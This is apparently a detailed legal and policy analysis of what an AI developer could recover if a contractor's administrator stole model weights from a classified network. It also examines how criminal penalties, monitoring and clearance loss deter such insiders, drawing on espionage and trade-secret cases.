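People have to sign *Standard Form 312* before they can see classified information. The regulation on FindLaw describes the form as a nondisclosure agreement between the United States and the employee. Signers assign to the government any money they make from an unauthorized disclosure of classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a similar promise by letting the government take the profits from a book that a former CIA officer had published without approval. If the administrator sold file (b), the government could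 claim the sale price, and the form would give the developer no share. The form's duties do not cover file (a) if it is unclassified.

Employers usually have their staff sign a broader agreement that also covers the secrets of customers and suppliers. The developer could enforce that agreement only if the parties meant it to benefit the developer. Otherwise only the employer could sue, and it might not want to because a trial would expose its own security failures.

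The Pentagon's procurement rules, the DFARS, come closer to giving the developer a direct claim. When the government passes one company's restricted software to another, a standard clause, *Limitations on the Use or Disclosure of Government-Furnished Information* (2023), requires the receiving contractor to put its employees under nondisclosure duties before they get access. The clause also makes the company named in the software's restrictive marking a third-party beneficiary, so that company can sue the contractor directly even though it did not sign the contract.

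The clause extends that right to suits against "any person to whom the Contractor has released or disclosed" the software. A developer could argue that this includes the administrator, but a contract does not normally bind an employee who never agreed to it. The developer would need to find the same promise in something the administrator signed.

If a contract lacks this clause, the receiving company normally has to sign the DFARS's *Use and nondisclosure agreement* instead. A representative signs for the whole company, and the software's owner again gets the right to sue. For software with restricted rights, the company must also tell the owner when and where it received the copy. It must destroy all copies within 30 days of a date set in the agreement and notify the owner that it has done so. Those notices would be very useful to a developer that cannot see into a classified network.

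Both documents apply only when the government hands over the software, so they do not help a developer that delivers its weights straight to Palantir or AWS. The clause's detailed duties cover commercial technical data but do not mention commercial software, although its right to sue covers marked software in general. The DFARS does not apply to other transaction agreements such as the Pentagon's 2025 AI awards, as Bodner notes in *The Agile Contractor Guide To DoD Data Rights*. A developer with such an agreement would have to negotiate these protections for itself.

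### Suing the administrator

The developer can sue the administrator under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 without a contract. Taking the weights by improper means is enough, and so is disclosing them without consent after getting them that way. The developer does not have to prove that the administrator meant anyone to benefit economically, a requirement that creates the biggest gap in the criminal law. An administrator who posted file (a) online out of conviction could therefore owe damages even if prosecutors could not bring a trade-secret charge.

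Under the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings*, a court can give the developer several remedies:

- An injunction, which is an order to stop using or sharing the weights, or to take steps to protect them.
- Damages for the developer's losses, plus any gain to the thief that those losses do not already reflect. The court can award a reasonable royalty instead.
- Up to twice that amount again if the theft was willful and malicious, so the total can be three times the basic award.
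- Attorney's fees, also for a willful and malicious theft.

In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can also have federal officers seize the drive without warning the administrator. The developer has to show that the administrator has the drive and would hide or destroy it if warned, and that an ordinary order would not work. It must also say where the drive is, as far as it reasonably can. The court holds a hearing within seven days and keeps the drive off every network until then, unless both sides agree otherwise.

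A seizure could protect the weights if it came before the administrator made another copy. But a developer that cannot see the host's logs will rarely know enough to request a seizure in time. The FBI would probably want the drive first, since it came from a Secret server. The developer is unlikely to miss the deadline to sue, which is three years after it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

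The whistleblower immunity in the same chapter as the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* blocks civil suits as well as prosecution. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't cannot collect the extra damages or attorney's fees from an employee it failed to tell. The developer does not employ the administrator, so the host's failure to give notice should not affect the developer's claim.

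A civil servant or service member may have another protection. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, if the attorney general certifies that a federal employee was acting within the scope of the job, the United States replaces the employee as the defendant in most suits for money over wrongful acts. This would matter if a supervisor had ordered the administrator to copy the weights to an unlicensed server. The attorney general would have little reason to certify this for someone who stole weights to sell them, because that person was not doing the government's work. The act also has an exception for suits under federal statutes that authorize claims against individuals, and a developer could argue that the Defend Trade Secrets Act is one of them. Contractors' employees do not get this protection.

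The main problem is collecting the money. If a court orders the administrator to pay $1 billion, and the administrator then earns $80,000 a year after tax, the developer could collect about $20,000 a year from those wages, because federal law generally limits wage garnishment for ordinary debts to a quarter of take-home pay. After 20 years the developer would have $400,000, or 0.04% of the judgment. Tripling the judgment to $3 billion would not increase the amount collected.

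Even an unusually rich engineer may be unable to pay. Google won a $179 million arbitration award against Anthony Levandowski, who had left its self-driving car project to start a company that Uber bought. He had broken promises to Google, including by recruiting its staff. Google had once paid him about $120 million, yet he filed for bankruptcy on the day a court confirmed the award in March 2020. Bankruptcy does not cancel debts for willful and malicious injury, so the administrator could owe a judgment for life. That would punish the administrator severely, but the developer would recover little.

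### Suing a company that bought the weights

An American company that knowingly bought file (a) would be a much better defendant. The Act covers anyone who acquires a trade secret knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. An injunction would be more useful against a company with thousands of chips and customers than against an administrator with a drive. In the best-known case of this kind, Waymo, the sister company that took over Google's self-driving project, sued Uber in February 2017 over files that Levandowski had downloaded. Uber settled a year later for stock worth about $245 million.

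A quick injunction may reduce the damages, though. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), a federal appeals court in New York threw out an award of about $285 million for the development costs Syntel had avoided, because TriZetto's secrets had kept their value and a court had already barred Syntel from using them. If a rival stole a model that cost $1 billion to develop, and within a month a court barred the rival from using it, the developer might have trouble recovering the $1 billion. Other courts have been more willing to award avoided development costs.

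The Act also applies to conduct abroad if an act in furtherance of the theft, such as copying the weights from an American server, took place in the United States. But a foreign company with no American assets can ignore a judgment, and a foreign intelligence service would claim immunity. If the administrator posts the weights publicly, the developer may not know who has them.

### Suing the host

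The host usually has more money than the administrator and is easier to find than the buyer. If the host has a contract with the developer, the simplest claim is breach of contract. A theft alone does not prove a breach. A host that promised only "reasonable security" could answer that it followed the government's rules and hired a cleared employee who turned out to be dishonest. The developer's case would be stronger if the contract required specific controls, such as two-person approval for every copy of the weights, and the host skipped them.

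The size of the claim depends mostly on the liability cap. Technology contracts often limit each side's liability to about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. They sometimes raise or remove the cap for breaches of confidentiality. Whether the cap applies to theft of the weights could matter more to a developer than all the contract's promises about security. The caps in agreements for classified AI deployments are not public.

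An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal costs, may not help either. Under the DFARS clause, a contractor that misuses another company's software must indemnify the government, not the software's owner. The developer also cannot expect the agency to promise unlimited compensation because, as Bodner notes, such a promise may violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which stops agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided.

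A developer that has no contract with the host could sue it for negligence. Defense contractors often respond to such suits that a court should treat them like the government, which is immune from many suits. The Supreme Court weakened that defense in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor built a bomb inside Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured in the attack, sued Fluor for negligent supervision. An Army investigation had found that Fluor's poor supervision was the main cause. The Court ruled 6–3 that federal law did not block the suit, because the military had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct Hencely complained about.

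A host that let an administrator break government rules by plugging a private drive into a Secret server would be in a similar position to Fluor. Its case for immunity would, if anything, be weaker, since the server would probably be far from any battlefield. In another 2026 case, about the private prison company GEO Group, the justices wrote that "Sovereign immunity belongs alone to the government" (Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*). A contractor can still defend itself by proving that it did what the government lawfully told it to do. But if the trial judge rejects that defense, the contractor cannot appeal until the case ends (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*), which gives hosts more reason to settle.

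These rulings remove a federal obstacle, but a developer would still need a right to compensation under state law. Hencely had a fractured skull and brain injuries, while a developer would have lost only money, and many states do not allow negligence suits over purely financial losses. Many also have trade-secret laws that replace other claims based on the same theft. Under those laws, the developer would normally have to show that the host itself took or disclosed the weights, or was legally responsible for an employee who did. Courts usually do not hold employers responsible for thefts that employees commit for their own benefit. Congress could also restore some of the protection that contractors lost. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists a law overruling *Hencely* among Congress's options.

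A host also risks losing future government work. Contracting officers record each contractor's performance at least once a year, and agencies consult those records when they choose suppliers (Trope). But the developer has no direct say in the records, and a large host can survive a bad one, because the Pentagon usually keeps considering bids from big contractors even after ending one of their major contracts for default (Trope). A bad record would do more harm to a small integrator that depends on one agency.

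### Suing the government

Nobody can sue the federal government for money unless Congress has consented, a rule called sovereign immunity. The Defend Trade Secrets Act does not clearly give that consent, and it rules out private suits over a government entity's "otherwise lawful activity". A developer therefore has to bring one of four older kinds of claim. All four fit deliberate misuse of the weights by the agency better than theft by an insider.

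**Tort claims.** The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over wrongful acts that federal employees commit within the scope of their jobs, if a private person would be liable under state law. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a drug company sued because the Food and Drug Administration had put the company's manufacturing secrets on its website. The government argued that the Act excludes claims over discretionary decisions. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed because the law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets, so they had no discretion to do it.

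A developer could use that case if an official gave its weights to a competitor. It would not help much with the administrator, because the Act does not cover the acts of independent contractors, and the administrator works for one. A civil servant who stole the weights for private gain would be acting outside the job. The developer could argue instead that the agency supervised its staff badly, but courts often treat supervision and security as matters of discretion. The developer's best argument would be that the agency broke a specific mandatory rule, such as a ban on private drives.

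**Contract claims.** A company can sue the government for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), that court held the Air Force liable for sharing a company's confidential data on munitions equipment with its competitors. The Air Force had promised to protect the data in a cooperative research agreement. Like the Pentagon's AI awards, that agreement was not an ordinary procurement contract, so the case suggests that a developer could also enforce a confidentiality promise in an other transaction agreement.

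The agreement has to contain such a promise, and the developer has to be a party to the agreement. If Palantir holds the contract with the agency, Palantir would normally have to bring the claim against its own customer on the developer's behalf. But in *Avue Technologies v. HHS* (2024), an appeals court allowed a software company that sold through a reseller to try to prove that its license was a contract with the government. The court did not decide whether it was.

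An ordinary defense contract requires the contractor to keep working during a dispute (Trope). A developer bound by that rule could not withhold its next model to make the agency investigate a theft.

**Takings.** The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this rule. The agency could owe compensation if it disclosed data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. It could disclose data submitted later, under a new law, without paying, because Monsanto knew the new terms when it submitted that data.

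The same reasoning would protect a developer that delivered its weights under a clear promise of secrecy, and hurt one whose license allowed wide sharing. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court declined to apply the reasoning about later data to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special benefit the government grants in exchange for property. That limits the government's power to demand secrets from companies that only want to sell a product, but it is less help to a developer that chose to sell to the Pentagon on terms it had read. A government decision to give the weights to a rival for maintenance might be a taking, but an insider's theft for personal gain is not, because a taking has to result from authorized government action.

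**Copyright.** Congress has consented to suits over copyright infringement by the government or by contractors acting with its authorization or consent. The facts of these suits are the closest to those of a classified AI deployment, and the results are discouraging for developers.

Bitmanagement, a German company, licensed 3D graphics software to the Navy through a reseller. The license let the Navy install the software widely but allowed only 20 people to use it at once. The Navy agreed to enforce the limit with a tracking program, which did not work, and the software ended up on more than 429,000 computers. Bitmanagement sued in July 2016 and asked for $200 per copy, or $85,913,400. It received $154,400, about 0.2% of that, plus compensation for delay. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), eight and a half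 years after the suit began.

The court based damages on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. It considered the license the two sides would have agreed on just before the infringement began, and found that the price would have depended mostly on use. Nobody had opened most of the copies. An agency that left forgotten copies of a model on a hundred servers could likewise argue that it owed little for the unused ones.

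The Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) involved a contractor host. 4DD's software combined medical records from different databases, and the Pentagon bought licenses for 64 processor cores and 50 users. Its lead contractor then made thousands of extra copies while adapting the software to the government's network. 4DD could not monitor the copying because the software's copy-detection tools would have created security risks on that network, and the government was supposed to monitor its own compliance. While the two sides negotiated payment for the extra copies, a government official ordered the deletion of all the copies in a government test center, and the government did not mention those copies in the talks.

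4DD sued the government in 2015 for more than $5 billion. The trial court found that the government had exceeded its license by 290,334 cores and 171,421 users. It awarded 4DD $12.7 million and penalized the government about $1.1 million for destroying evidence. The court valued backup copies at a fifth of the price of other copies, and copies in a computer's working memory at nothing. Running a model also copies its weights into memory, so a developer could not expect to recover much for those copies.

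In July 2026 the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the trial court had lowered the price to account for the Pentagon's later cancellation of the project. Nobody could have foreseen that cancellation at the time of the imagined negotiation. The new award could be higher, according to Wiley's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026), although the developer cannot collect extra damages for willful infringement. 4DD has since asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Lyskawa's *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* (2026), so the amount it will recover is still undecided eleven years after it sued.

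An AI developer would have two further problems. Copyright may not protect weights at all, and the government does not authorize or consent to an insider's theft. A copyright suit is better suited to cases where an agency runs more copies than it paid for, provided the developer can find out.

A developer that learns of a planned disclosure in time has the better option of asking a court to stop it. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, the criminal law that forbids federal employees to reveal business secrets. It also held that companies can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release information in violation of that law. Blocking the release keeps the weights secret, and nobody has to calculate their value.

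### When secrecy ends the case

Even a good claim can fail because the evidence is secret. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep evidence out of court, even in a suit between private companies, if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The procedures that help courts handle classified evidence in criminal trials do not apply to civil cases, and a developer who sues cannot force the government to choose between revealing a secret and dropping a prosecution, as a criminal defendant sometimes can.

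The leading contract case is *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). In 1991 the Navy canceled the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, and blamed the two contractors, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. It demanded about $1.35 billion back. The contractors argued that the government had caused the delays by refusing to share what it knew about stealth technology, and they wanted about $1.2 billion more. The courts could not test that argument without revealing military secrets. The Supreme Court unanimously left both sides where they had been on the day they sued, so the contractors kept the money they had received but got nothing more. The companies settled in 2014 by agreeing to provide aircraft and credits worth about $400 million.

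That rule is bad for developers because the party asking for money loses. A developer already paid for its model could keep the payment, but one seeking compensation for stolen weights would get nothing. The ruling covers disputes over government contracts, so a suit against a host or a rival company might end differently.

Judges can let a case proceed even if it touches on a state secret. In *Crater v. Lucent* (2005), the government intervened in a private dispute over an underwater fiber-optic connector and claimed the state-secrets privilege. An appeals court revived the trade-secret and contract claims because the trial judge had dismissed them without first working out exactly what secrets the inventors claimed. A developer suing over file (a) could take the same approach by using a hash to prove that the stolen file was its own and keeping the agency's missions out of the case.

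Proving that the host was careless would be much harder, because the access logs, the network's design and the security rules may all be classified. The state secrets privilege can also cover facts that newspapers have already reported. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm whether the CIA had run a detention site in Poland, even though the site had been widely reported.

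A court might dismiss a suit by a developer with a secret intelligence contract. Since *Totten v. United States* (1876), which concerned a Civil War spy's unpaid salary, courts have dismissed suits that depend on a secret espionage agreement. The announced Pentagon deals are public, so this rule should not affect them.

### What the developer might recover for file (a)

Suppose the stolen model cost $1 billion to develop and the leak destroys all of that value. The administrator sells file (a) for $2 million and spends half the money. The administrator's employer is a contractor whose contract with the developer caps the host's liability at $20 million. These figures are assumptions, as are the times in the table, except those for copyright suits.

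| Defendant | Best claim | What the developer might collect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Defend Trade Secrets Act | About $1.4 million: what is left of the price, plus 20 years of garnished wages | 1 to 3 years for a judgment, then decades to collect |
| Contractor host | Breach of contract | Up to $20 million, or much more if the cap excludes theft of the weights | 2 to 5 years |
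| American company that bought the file | Defend Trade Secrets Act | An injunction, and anything from very little to hundreds of millions of dollars | 1 to 5 years |
| The government | None that fits a theft by a contractor's employee | Probably nothing | 8 to 11 years or more for the copyright suits over extra copies |

Even $1.4 million is a high estimate, because the government might confiscate the remaining $1 million first and the administrator might be in prison for years. A criminal investigation could also delay the civil suit, since judges often pause civil cases until the related prosecution ends. Frontier models lose value quickly, so an injunction granted after three years may protect a model that is no longer worth much.

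If the buyer is abroad or the file is public, the host is the most likely defendant, and the cap would limit the developer's recovery to $20 million, or 2% of its loss. That payment would still matter to the host, because it could exceed what the host earns from the deployment in a year. Without a contract, the developer would have to rely on an uncertain negligence claim.

The developer's chances are worse with file (b). The file may contain the whole commercial model in altered form, so the loss could be just as large. But the developer's uncleared lawyers could not examine it, and a test of how much of the base model survived might reveal what the agency had taught the model. The government would have strong grounds to claim the privilege. If the file were a separate adapter, the developer would have lost little, unless the administrator had also taken the base weights.

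## How much do these penalties deter host insiders?

The threat of prison probably stops some administrators who would otherwise sell the weights, but a longer maximum sentence adds little deterrence if they expect nobody to notice the copying. Civil suits add even less, since an administrator could not pay a large judgment. No host insider is publicly known to have stolen model weights from a classified network, so the evidence comes from research on ordinary crime and from cases of people with clearances who took other secrets.

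### What research finds about punishment

Criminologists distinguish between the likelihood, severity and speed of punishment. Likelihood seems to matter most. Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) found consistent evidence that a greater police presence deters crime, and found that lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes another essay by Nagin, describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

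More recent reviews mostly agree, though they differ on speed. NSI's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. In a 2017 chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin is less sure that speed has a clear effect even in theory, because people always gain by paying a fine later but may sensibly prefer to serve a prison sentence sooner.

The 2017 chapter also suggests one reason why the likelihood of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. Getting caught has informal consequences, such as other people's disapproval, and many of these are the same whether the sentence is two years or ten. An administrator who needs a clearance to work would also lose their career.

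Most of this research is about ordinary crimes, and administrators differ from most people who commit them. They have good salaries to lose and time to plan, and they may know exactly what the host monitors. These differences could make them more sensitive to penalties than most offenders, or more confident of avoiding them. Deterrence depends on the risk they perceive, so a host that keeps excellent monitoring secret may catch more thieves without deterring any.

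The finding on severity is also limited to adding years to sentences that are already long, so a ten-year maximum may still deter better than a one-year maximum. Selling file (a), the base weights, to an American rival already carries the same ten-year maximum as passing on national defense information, so classifying the weights would add little to the penalty a seller faces. But for someone who posts the file online for reasons of principle, classification could raise the maximum from almost nothing to ten years, and the research on long sentences is a poor guide to the effect of such a large increase.

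### How insiders' cases have ended

The table lists seven people with clearances who were charged under the Espionage Act, then the two trade-secret defendants, Linwei Ding and Peter Williams. The last column is the sum of the maximum sentences for the counts of conviction, or for the charges if the case is unresolved.

| Insider | Conduct | Time until discovery | Main offense | Sentence | Maximum |
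|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Martin, intelligence contractor | Kept a vast amount of classified material at home | About 20 years | Keeping defense information, 1 count | 9 years | 10 years |
| Joshua Schulte, CIA programmer | Gave the CIA's hacking tools to WikiLeaks | About 11 months | Espionage Act and computer crimes | 40 years, partly for child abuse images | 10 years for each Espionage Act count |
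| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard IT specialist | Posted hundreds of documents in a chatroom | About a year | Keeping and sharing defense information, 6 counts | 15 years | 60 years |
| Abraham Lemma, contractor IT administrator | Sent documents to Ethiopian officials | Over 2 years | Conspiracy to send defense information to a foreign government | Agreed range of 10 to 22 years | Life |
| Asif Rahman, CIA analyst | Leaked documents on Israel's plans to attack Iran | Under a month | Keeping and sharing defense information, 2 counts | 37 months | 20 years |
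| Nathan Laatsch, Defense Intelligence Agency IT specialist | Offered secrets to a foreign government | Under a month | Sending defense information to a foreign government | Pleaded guilty in August 2026 | Life |
| Aurelio Perez-Lugones, contractor system administrator | Allegedly gave reports to a journalist | At most 10 weeks | Keeping and sharing defense information, 6 counts | Charged in January 2026 | 60 years |
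| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | Copied documents on AI computers | About 19 months | Theft of trade secrets, 7 counts | 1 day less than a year | 70 years |
| Peter Williams, defense contractor executive | Sold hacking tools to a Russian broker | About 3 years | Theft of trade secrets, 2 counts | 87 months | 20 years |

Most of these sentences are far below the maximum. Ding's was about 1% of it, Rahman's 15%, Teixeira's 25% and Williams's 36%. Martin's reached 90%, but only because prosecutors had dropped 19 of his 20 counts. The Justice Department says in *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense*, its announcement of the charges against Perez-Lugones, that actual sentences are typically shorter than the maximum.

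Taking classified information does not always bring a longer sentence than taking a trade secret. Williams got more than twice as long as Rahman, although Rahman leaked Top Secret documents and the tools Williams sold may not have been classified. Two other people who leaked to the press, Terry Albury of the FBI and Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, got 48 and 63 months (ClearanceJobs (2026)). Sentences are much longer when the recipient is a foreign government, as in Lemma's case, or when the damage is enormous, as in Schulte's. System administrators are not treated more leniently. Christopher Glenn, who ran computers for a contractor at an air base in Honduras, copied files from a commander's account in 2012 (ClearanceJobs (2015)) and got ten years.

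The time until discovery varies more than the prison sentences and seems to depend on whether the stolen material becomes public. Rahman leaked the documents in October 2024, they soon appeared on social media, and the FBI arrested him in November (Washington Examiner's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to prison for illegally sharing ‘top secret’ information* (2025)). He pleaded guilty exactly three months after the leak, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA analyst pleads guilty to transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*.

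Publication also left a clue in the Perez-Lugones case. FBI agent Johnson (2026) alleges in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* that on October 28, 2025, Perez-Lugones printed a screenshot of a Top Secret report, and that his poor cropping had made one of the report's four final points illegible. Three days later, *The Washington Post* quoted the other three.

People who keep quiet go undetected for much longer. Martin took material for two decades (the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Federal Charge of Willful Retention*). Lemma used his administrator access to remove Top Secret information from a secure facility, and conspired with Ethiopian officials from 2021 until his arrest in August 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). The State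 Department, one of the agencies where he worked, found him during a security review prompted by Teixeira's leak, so he might have gone undetected for longer without that leak.

Schulte's theft is the closest match to copying weights, because he took a large collection of software from a server when he copied backups from a CIA development network in 2016. A CIA task force later found that the network lacked user activity monitoring and that its users shared administrator passwords. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing the tools in March 2017. The task force warned that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept it secret, the CIA might still not have known. Investigators could only estimate that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range much wider than the two terabytes of the hypothetical model.

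An administrator who posted the weights online would probably face investigators within weeks, but one who quietly sold them to a foreign laboratory could go unnoticed for years. By the time anyone made an arrest, the weights might be obsolete.

The table also makes detection look more certain than it is, because it leaves out people who were never caught. Press leaks give a rough idea of how many people that could be. Agencies referred 208 leaks of classified information to the Justice Department in 2017 and 2018. The department charged eight people over leaks to the press in all four years of President Trump's first term, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026). Even if all eight cases came from those two years, that would be one person charged for every 26 referrals.

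Someone who steals weights could be more likely to be caught than someone who leaks a report. Hundreds of officials may have read a leaked report, which makes the source hard to find, and one leaker can account for several referrals. Very few people at a host can copy the weights, so investigators would start with a short list of suspects, but only if somebody notices the theft.

### An expected-penalty example

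Suppose the administrator in the example could face either of two threats. In the first, the law is harsh but the host monitors its servers poorly, so a thief has a 20% chance of conviction and would get ten years. In the second, the law is milder but the monitoring is good, so the chance is 60% and the sentence is four years. These numbers are invented. The expected time in prison is the chance of conviction multiplied by the sentence:

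- Harsh law, poor monitoring: 0.2 × 10 = 2 years
- Milder law, good monitoring: 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 years

The four-year sentence is the slightly bigger threat, and two realistic adjustments widen the gap. First, people tend to care less about events far in the future. If each year in prison counts for 10% less than the year before, ten years feel like about 6.5 and four years feel like about 3.4. Second, a conviction ends the administrator's career whatever the sentence. The last row assumes that losing the career is as bad as three years in prison.

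| Calculation | 10 years at 20% | 4 years at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years in prison | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| With later years discounted | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| With the lost career added | 1.9 | 3.9 |

The threat with good monitoring is now twice as big. On these assumptions, Congress could not close the gap with a longer sentence. Later years count for so little that even an endless prison term would feel like only ten years. With the lost career added and a 20% chance of conviction, the threat would be 0.2 × (10 + 3) = 2.6, still well below the 3.9 with good monitoring.

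A real host can use both a severe law and good monitoring, and they work best together. A ten-year sentence with a 60% chance of being caught and convicted comes to about 5.7 by the method used in the last row. The question for weights is whether classifying them also changes that chance.

It could lower that chance, because the developer's uncleared staff can't examine a leaked sample and prosecutors may drop a case to protect secrets. Whether these drawbacks outweigh the advantages of a national security investigation depends on how hard the agency and the host look for thieves.

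### What classification changes apart from the maximum sentence

Prosecutors could describe Perez-Lugones's behavior in detail because the system recorded so much of it. According to the affidavits, he pasted screenshots into Word documents with harmless titles before printing them, but his employer could retrieve copies of what he printed. Video later showed him looking back and forth between a classified screen and a yellow notepad. ClearanceJobs credits his detection to the employer's insider-risk program, which government rules require.

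Weights are harder to steal than reports in one respect, because a thief can't copy them out by hand and has to move a huge file to a drive or across a network. But an administrator may be able to disguise the transfer as a backup or delete the record of it. Schulte deleted logs to hide what he had done. An adapter is easier to hide, since it may be no bigger than an ordinary document.

Most of this monitoring comes with the classified network, so it covers both file (a), the base weights, and file (b), the weights trained on Secret reports. Marking the base weights Secret would improve detection only if the host then monitored them more closely.

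An agency can revoke someone's clearance without a conviction if it doubts their reliability, and courts rarely second-guess its judgment. This makes losing a clearance much more likely than prison, and faster. Perez-Lugones, who had worked as a government contractor since 2002, had lost his job and clearance by the time his lawyer argued for his release in May 2026, according to AlterNet's *Navy veteran accused of leaking classified info released by judge* (2026). The CIA fired Rahman after his arrest, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison*. An administrator who copied unclassified weights would probably lose their job and clearance too.

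**Counterintelligence investigators.** Agents from the FBI's counterintelligence division worked on the Perez-Lugones case. On the day they stopped him outside his home, they searched his phone, house, car and workplace, and found a Secret document in a lunch box. The FBI also investigates trade-secret thefts, even when nothing classified is involved, and it used similar methods against Ding. But a private company can handle a theft quietly, while a cleared contractor has to report the suspected loss of classified information. File (a) might get the same attention at first, because officials would not know what else was on the drive. Once they were sure the drive held nothing classified, the case would compete with other trade-secret thefts for agents' time.

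Prosecutors often argue that people who know secrets are too dangerous to release before trial. In the Perez-Lugones case they wrote that "the Government cannot seize everything in his head", and they made similar arguments about Winner, Martin, Teixeira and Rahman (The Dissenter's *In Their Heads*). A judge reversed an earlier decision to let Rahman wait for his trial at home (The Intercept (2024)). Where this argument succeeds, punishment in effect starts on the day of arrest, before any conviction.

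Detention isn't automatic, though. A magistrate judge first ordered Perez-Lugones's release. The Dissenter reports that another judge overruled that decision, while CBS News reports that his lawyers weren't ready to argue the point and consented to detention. He spent almost four months in jail before a third judge put him on home detention with location monitoring and barred him from using internet-connected devices (*Judge orders release of contractor accused of sharing classified info*, 2026). A former Army contractor accused of revealing details about a commando unit also got home detention in 2026 (the Associated Press' *Ex-Army contractor, accused of leaking classified information, to be released*).

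The argument for detaining someone because of the secrets in their head is weak for model weights, because nobody can memorize a trillion numbers. Prosecutors would instead argue that the administrator might have hidden another copy, as they did with Martin, who they said might have material in "still-hidden physical locations" or online. A hidden copy is just as plausible when the weights are a trade secret. A judge would probably take the argument more seriously if the missing copy was classified Secret, but might also detain someone who had an unclassified copy and a foreign buyer.

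These consequences deter only people who know about them beforehand. Because there is no published rule on classifying weights, an administrator may not know which penalties apply to file (b) unless the host labels it. But knowing the rules does not always deter people. Perez-Lugones passed online training on unauthorized disclosure in September 2025, the month before the first alleged leak. The judge who sentenced Teixeira said Teixeira had received extensive training and warnings about the penalties (the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*).

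### Which motives respond to penalties?

The traditional list of spies' motives is money, ideology, coercion and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (2014) traces the list to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Grievance against an employer or government is often listed as a fifth motive.

The Defense Department has studied these motives for decades. The Washington Times (2008) reported on a study in which Katherine Herbig tallied the sole or main motive of each American known to have spied.

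| Main motive | Began before 1990 | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 77 | 10 |
| Ideology or loyalty to a foreign power or cause | 22 | 17 |

Before 1990, money was three and a half times as common a motive as ideology, but afterward it was less common than ideology. Another ten people since 1990 had other motives. Herbig cautioned that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to show a trend, and the study could count only identified spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the research to 209 people and counted leaks, export violations and economic espionage along with classic espionage. This broader group is a better match for weights, because an insider could leak them to the public or sell them to a company as well as give them to a foreign state.

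People who steal for **money** should respond best to penalties, because they are already comparing gains with losses. In the table of cases, money is most obviously the motive of Ding and Williams, partly because ordinary trade-secret theft requires an economic purpose. It may also be a more common motive for stealing weights than for stealing reports, since many companies would want a frontier model and few would want a report on a foreign navy.

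Penalties deter insiders motivated by **ideology** less. Someone who posts the weights in the belief that no company should control them has succeeded once enough people have downloaded the file. A later arrest does not undo that, so the host has to stop the upload. Laatsch worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's own Insider Threat Division and presumably understood the risk better than most, but he still sent an email denouncing the Trump administration and offering secrets to a "friendly foreign government" (ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*).

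**Grievance** can make people ignore consequences that would normally stop them. Prosecutors said Perez-Lugones told investigators he was angry about recent government activity (CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he ‘mishandled classified information’* (2026)). A prosecutor later said he had "thrown everything away" to get back at the administration. Schulte had fallen out with a coworker and his managers, and the CIA had removed some of his administrator rights before the theft, but he restored them. A host can reduce the risk from a grievance more by settling the dispute, or by removing the person's access completely, than by reminding them of the maximum sentence.

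Insiders motivated by **ego** are easier to catch but not necessarily easier to deter. Teixeira shared his documents with a chatroom of gamers and military enthusiasts, and members passed them on to other sites (GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024)). Showing off requires an audience, and any member of it can report the leak. People who want admiration may not think about that before they leak. If anything deters them, it is more likely to be a visible sign that the host checks every large transfer than a statute they have never read.

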